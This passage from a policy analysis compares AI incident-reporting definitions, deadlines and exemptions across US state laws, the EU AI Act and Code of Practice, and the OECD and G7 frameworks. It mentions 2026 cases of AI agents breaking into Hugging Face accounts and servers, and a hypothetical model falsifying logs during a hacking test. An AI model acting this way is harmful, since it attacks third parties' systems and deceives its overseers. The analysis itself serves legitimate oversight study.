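A developer avoids few duties under the state laws by keeping a model in-house, because those laws cover a frontier model from the start of training. Large developers' frameworks must also include an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

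Keeping a model internal can avoid more duties in the EU, because most duties there depend on placing a model on the market. However, the guidelines count internal use as placing on the market if the company couldn't supply a product or service to others without the model's work, or if that work affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that screens every message to a public chatbot would probably qualify, while one that only suggests experiments to researchers probably wouldn't. It is less clear whether a model that writes most of a public product's code would qualify.

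The Commission's guidelines define "model" broadly enough that an internal model and a released one count as one model if both come from the same large pre-training run by the same provider. The duties then cover both. This could determine whether the duties cover the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has called the prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but similar scale doesn't show that the two share a pre-training run. A developer therefore has the strongest case for avoiding the duties when it trains a model from scratch and uses it only for research.

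The same idea can also help a developer. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, and the guidelines apply this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. A company that kept improving a base model from early 2025 could claim the later date for each new version. But its base model would be getting old, and the deadline is only eight months away.

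OpenAI's prototype shows that it can be unclear whether a definition covers an internal model. It doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to avoid a duty, since companies have ordinary reasons not to release research prototypes, and OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office anyway.

### Withholding a model from the EU

A developer can also keep a model off the EU market. If it excludes EU use "in a clear and unequivocal way" and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the other company becomes the provider. It might then have to send the AI Office incident reports about a model it didn't train and can't fully inspect. Without a clear exclusion, the original developer becomes the provider once the product reaches the EU.

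A developer can avoid Article 55's reporting duty by never putting its model on the EU market, but the model can still cause harm there. For example, an agent running on the model in Texas could break into a server in Munich.

The clearest documented case predates the EU's duties for general-purpose models. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next image-capable Llama model in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Its main concern was whether data protection law would let it train on Europeans' data, not incident reporting. Meta has not stayed out of the EU since, and its *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch of its personal agent on December 7.

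Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a weaker example. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic was under pressure in 2026 to give EU institutions access to Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. That dispute was about officials examining the model, so it is not evidence that Anthropic kept Mythos from European customers to avoid the AI Act.

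### Classing an event as part of a test

The state laws exclude deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A developer could try to widen that exclusion by writing "may also reveal deception" into the plan for every test. If a model then falsified its logs during a hacking exercise, the developer could say the exercise was designed to elicit deception. A court would probably compare the plan with what the test measured, but only if the attorney general heard about the event. The exclusion wouldn't help with a break-in that injured someone, because it applies only to deception.

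EU law does not cover testing before release, and lawyers disagree about how it applies when a test reaches real systems. Under the guidelines, a developer cannot treat a commercial preview as a test, because making a model available in the EU through an API counts as placing it on the market, even if access is free.

No developer is publicly known to have relabelled an event as a test to avoid reporting it. Most of the 2026 break-ins happened during genuine tests.

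### Refusing to sign the Code of Practice

Declining to sign is the only route that a major developer has openly taken. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), but that chapter contains the incident deadlines, which are the most relevant part of the Code here. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, according to TechInformed.

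By refusing to sign the Code, Meta avoids its fixed reporting deadlines and its detailed requirements for what reports must contain, but Meta is still bound by Article 55. The guidelines give the AI Office's view that Article 55 itself covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including stolen model weights. If a court agreed, that reading would bind Meta as much as any signatory.

Refusing to sign the Code puts a company at a disadvantage, and the Code is becoming the benchmark even for companies that refuse. Non-signatories must show that they comply by other adequate means, and the European Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's point by point. They may also face more requests for information, and they can't cite commitments under the Code to reduce a fine. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, found that the AI Office assumed in its first requests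 that a company had either signed the Code or was meeting its three chapters in another way.

Whether this is arbitrage depends on Meta's motives. A company that believes a voluntary code exceeds the law is entitled to follow only the law. The better test will be how Meta handles its incidents. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. No public information shows whether Meta reported its incident to the AI Office, or how quickly.

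### Developers that do more than they have to

Several developers have also done more than the narrowest reading of their duties requires. OpenAI's reports to the AI Office are the best-known case. Foo (2026) quotes EU officials as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. KFGO reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in spring 2026, before the AI Office had enforcement powers.

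There is less evidence that developers apply the strictest rule everywhere. OpenAI uses one governance framework for both SB 53 and the EU Code, and that framework covers harmful manipulation, though only the Code requires this. One document is easier to maintain than two, so convenience alone can lead a developer to apply the stricter rule more widely. But OpenAI keeps its promise to halt development of a Critical model in a separate document, and it reportedly didn't tell the AI Office about two other incidents.

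These companies were under intense scrutiny at the time, and reporting early is an easy way to win a regulator's trust. Their conduct shows that large developers don't always take the least demanding option when people are watching. It is weak evidence of what a less prominent company would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

### Do large developers want rules that burden their rivals?

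The Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 53's thresholds are meant to cover the largest developers and spare smaller ones. Raising the revenue threshold during drafting also spared some middle-sized developers the heavier duties. The state laws therefore don't fit well with the common suspicion that large AI companies support regulation because smaller competitors can't afford it.

The suspicion is more plausible for companies just above the threshold. If an Illinois audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.004 percent for one earning $50 billion.

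It also has more force in Europe, where the systemic-risk class has no revenue test. Governments, too, have competitive reasons to want a definition changed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

Anthropic's proposal for a lower American compute threshold is poor evidence of an attack on small rivals, because it would apply only to large developers, including Anthropic. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* describes a push for industry-led safety standards in Europe that deserves closer attention. Under the AI Act, following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, but signing the Code does not. If Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others do most of the drafting,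 the easiest way for a smaller provider to prove compliance may require a monitoring team it can't afford.

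## What have efforts to align the definitions achieved?

Efforts to align the definitions have changed binding law only in American states. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois then adopted the same terms. International bodies have produced a common reporting framework, a questionnaire for developers and several technical standards, and the European Commission has proposed a shared reporting portal. None of these appears to have changed which AI incidents a company must report.

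### How three states came to use the same words

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless she could replace its entire text with California's. New York governors can sign a bill in return for agreed changes, called chapter amendments, which the legislature then passes separately. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a text that took most of its wording from California and kept some of New York's provisions.

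Bores originally wanted developers to have a safety plan, get an outside review of it, protect staff who raise concerns and disclose major security incidents. The legislature had already dropped the outside review and the staff protections before the negotiation with Hochul. The disclosure requirement remained after that negotiation, but with California's definition of what developers had to disclose.

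Illinois followed in 2026 with less opposition. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape the bill, and the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists the Secure AI Project among that law's sponsors. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the audit requirement would force auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

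OpenAI had a broader reason to support matching laws. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states create a national rule in practice by passing the same law while Congress does nothing. Lawmakers told Dougherty that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but roughly 40 percent of its AI market.

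The California, New York and Illinois laws now share their main definitions. Their deadlines, penalties and audit rules still differ, and the later laws are mostly stricter. The wording also differs slightly. The New York text on the State Senate's website requires a large developer's safety framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each listed subject, while the Illinois General Assembly's text requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the extra detail among the protections that go beyond California's.

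Copying California also made New York's law stricter by lowering the casualty threshold and requiring smaller frontier developers to report incidents.

### What the shared wording cost

When New York rewrote its law, it gave up a definition that covered stolen weights and failures of control even if nobody was hurt. It also moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the version passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. She signed in December, so the original duties would have begun in March 2026, about four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Under the original text and timetable, New York would probably have been the only state entitled to a report about the attack, if the models were covered.

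Illinois Governor Pritzker signed the law on July 6, four days before the agents got into other people's Hugging Face accounts. The legislature had therefore adopted the injury condition before anyone outside OpenAI could have seen what that condition would leave out.

The condition that someone must be injured or killed is also easy to miss. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) lists unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident without mentioning this condition. A developer that relied on the alert would report more than the law requires, which does no harm, but a legislator might think the gap didn't exist.

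Correcting the shared definition will be harder than adopting it was. New York and Illinois copied California's wording into their own statutes instead of referring to California's law, so an amendment to that law would not change theirs. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations for expanding incident reporting. If California's legislature acts on them in 2027 and the other two states don't, a theft of model weights that injures no one could be reportable in California but not in New York or Illinois. The states would then lose the uniformity for which New York gave up its broader definition.

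Other states may well follow California again. Ziosi and colleagues argue in a Carnegie Endowment report that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. CSIS found similar bills at earlier stages in Michigan and Massachusetts, whose legislators can still choose a different definition of an incident.

### Can a federal standard replace state reports?

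All three state laws let developers follow a designated federal standard instead of filing state incident reports, which could one day spare them from reporting the same event to several governments. According to California's text on Counsel Stack, the federal reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and the federal text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that opts for the federal standard and then breaks it also breaks California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable against a developer that chose to rely on it.

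| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the agency designate a federal standard? | No, it "may" | No, it "may" | Yes, it "shall" |
| How it does so | By regulation | By regulation | On its website |
| What the federal standard can replace | State incident reporting | State incident reporting | Compliance with the whole Act, as far as the developer meets the federal standard |
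| Must the developer send the state copies of its federal reports? | No | Yes | No |
| Must the federal standard require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois agency must designate a federal standard, but it can do so only once one exists. Read literally, the Illinois provision is also the broadest, because it could let federal rules replace the state's requirements for both safety frameworks and incident reports. That may be why the legislature insisted that the federal standard require audits.

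The phrase "substantially equivalent" could be difficult to apply. Suppose a federal rule required developers to report every theft of a frontier model's weights within 30 days, whether or not it caused an injury. It would cover more events than California's law but allow twice as much time. None of the three laws has a rule for weighing a broader definition against a slower deadline. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would be an easier case for California and New York, because it combined broader triggers with a 72-hour deadline.

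No state appears to have used the provision. A May 2026 copy of Cal OES's reporting page lists no designated federal standard, and the laws in New York and Illinois are not yet in force. There is no obvious standard to designate. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting standard for AI models that would override state laws. Crowell & Moring found no result from that order by July 2026 and thought it unclear whether such a standard could override state law without clear authority from Congress. Federal agencies have since published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, but advice on handling an incident may not be equivalent to a duty to report it.

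If California or New York designates a federal standard, the state keeps control, because it must withdraw the designation if the standard stops meeting its conditions. But a federal law that overrode the state laws could be weaker than they are, and the states could do nothing about it.

The interoperability section that Illinois enacted mentions only federal standards, not European rules, so a developer that sends the AI Office a full report under the Code of Practice must still report separately to Illinois if the event qualifies there. A separate bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website would have connected the two systems. It would have treated a developer as compliant with one of the bill's duties if the developer agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the article behind the Code of Practice.

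### The OECD and G7 frameworks

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published in February 2025, is the most detailed international attempt to standardise incident reports. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The criteria include the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the AI system and its task. A report must cover the seven mandatory criteria to follow the framework, but the framework doesn't oblige any company to file one.

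The OECD framework standardises how people describe an event, but leaves each country to decide whether a developer must report it. It could still improve the reports that existing laws require. California's form must ask for four items, so a completed form could leave most of the OECD's criteria unanswered. But the statute doesn't expressly limit the form to those items, so the state could probably add questions about severity or the type of harm without changing its definition of an incident.

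The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act aims, among other things, to align with the OECD's framework and incident monitor. The Act and the OECD already defined a serious incident similarly, except that the OECD counts a violation of fundamental rights only if it is serious. The draft reads the Act more narrowly, which would remove much of that difference, though the Commission may have had other reasons for this reading. The wording of the Act's definition, in Article 3(49), is unchanged, and no country appears to have written the OECD framework's 29 criteria into law.

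The OECD also runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began in 2023. Developers voluntarily answer questions about how they follow the process's code of conduct, and the OECD publishes the answers. The code asks developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, but it doesn't define a reportable incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

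The answers describe a company's general practices, so a developer could explain how it handles incidents without listing any, even if its agents had broken into ten networks since its last submission. Two developers could also both say they report serious incidents when one counts only injuries and the other counts every escape. The framework makes companies' policies easier to compare, but it hasn't produced comparable data about events or changed any binding definition.

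### One EU portal, several definitions

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports of cybersecurity incidents and data breaches. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. A hospital whose patient records leaked could file one report, and the portal would send it to both the data protection authority and the cybersecurity authority.

The hospital would still have to work out whether the leak met each law's definition. The proposal covers reports under NIS2, GDPR, DORA, CER and the EU's rules on electronic identification, but not serious-incident reports under the AI Act, so a model developer would still have to report to the AI Office through a separate channel.

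The same proposal would change one binding reporting trigger. Organisations would have to notify data protection authorities only of breaches likely to create a high risk to people, within 96 hours instead of 72. Authorities would receive fewer reports, including fewer about data exposed by AI agents. The proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026, and does not appear to have become law by early December.

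### Do technical standards define an AI incident?

Standards bodies have mostly written rules for handling incidents, without settling what an AI incident is. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, calls for a plan for telling users about incidents, but the organisation has considerable freedom to decide which events the plan covers.

Older security standards are more definite. ISO/IEC 27000 defines an information security incident as one or more unwanted or unexpected security events that are significantly likely to compromise business operations and threaten information security. An event can qualify before it causes harm, so the theft of a model's weights would normally count, but fatal advice from a chatbot would not, because it does not threaten information security.

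The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act requires providers of these systems to have a quality management system that includes procedures for reporting serious incidents. A draft standard for quality management systems went out for public comment in October 2025. It can help a company decide which employee assesses an event and how quickly that person must act. But it must use the Act's definition of a serious incident, and it isn't aimed at developers of general-purpose models.

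A standard could still gain some legal force in the United States. The state laws require large frontier developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate international standards, and allow fines for developers that break their frameworks. If a developer adopted a standard's broad definition of an incident and promised to investigate every event that met it, the attorney general could enforce that promise, but it wouldn't create a duty to report those events to the state.

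### What public databases count

Without shared definitions, the number of AI incidents recorded depends on who is counting. Suppose delivery robots injure 10 pedestrians in a year and narrowly miss another 40. The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident, so it could record 50 incidents. Under the OECD's definitions, its monitor should record 10 incidents and 40 hazards. If no frontier model was involved, California's annual summary would include none of them.

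All three figures would be correct, but a journalist who compared the OECD's figure for one year with the AI Incident Database's figure for the next could report a fivefold increase when nothing had changed. Both databases also depend heavily on public reports, so they would miss an injury that nobody made public.

### Is a single vocabulary worth having?

Companies have an interest in uniform definitions. Crowell & Moring advises developers to build one compliance programme for all three states, designed around the shortest deadline. Regulators benefit too, since they can add up or compare reports only if the reports cover the same kinds of event. Uniform laws also weaken the complaint that developers face a patchwork of state rules. That could help the states politically because, according to DWT, the Trump administration has directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the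 way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

Identical definitions would probably save less work than they appear to. A developer has to detect and investigate escapes, thefts and deception before it can decide whether any definition applies. Checking the result against three definitions instead of one adds some legal work, but much less than the investigation requires. Shared forms, deadlines and portals would save much of the remaining effort without requiring the same reporting triggers everywhere.

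Different laws can also serve as experiments. CSIS describes the states as "laboratories of democracy" and argues that federal legislators should learn from them. If New York's original definition had taken effect in March 2026, officials would now have more than eight months of evidence on whether a broader trigger produces early warnings or many trivial reports. Three states instead share one definition, so there is no alternative to compare it with. Illinois's audits can still serve as an experiment because the legislature went beyond the common text.

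Alignment can also produce rules that companies already accept. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" had become law. A text with few requirements is easier to agree on, and legislators in the next state can then copy it without repeating the argument. This happened with the definition of an incident, though the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois show that it isn't inevitable.

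An early consensus can also be wrong. CSIS reported in its analysis up to June 2026 that proposals to require a shutdown mechanism for dangerous models had lost support. By September, after the summer's break-ins, Governor Newsom was asking officials to consider a "kill switch".

States would therefore do better to agree on how to describe events than to insist on the same trigger for reporting them. Suppose New York required reports of all thefts of model weights and received six in a year, one of which led to an injury, while California kept its present definition and received only that one. The totals would differ, but if both states recorded whether anyone was hurt, an analyst could still compare the injury cases and treat the other five as additional information. The OECD's framework already has categories for harm, so the states wouldn't have to invent their own.
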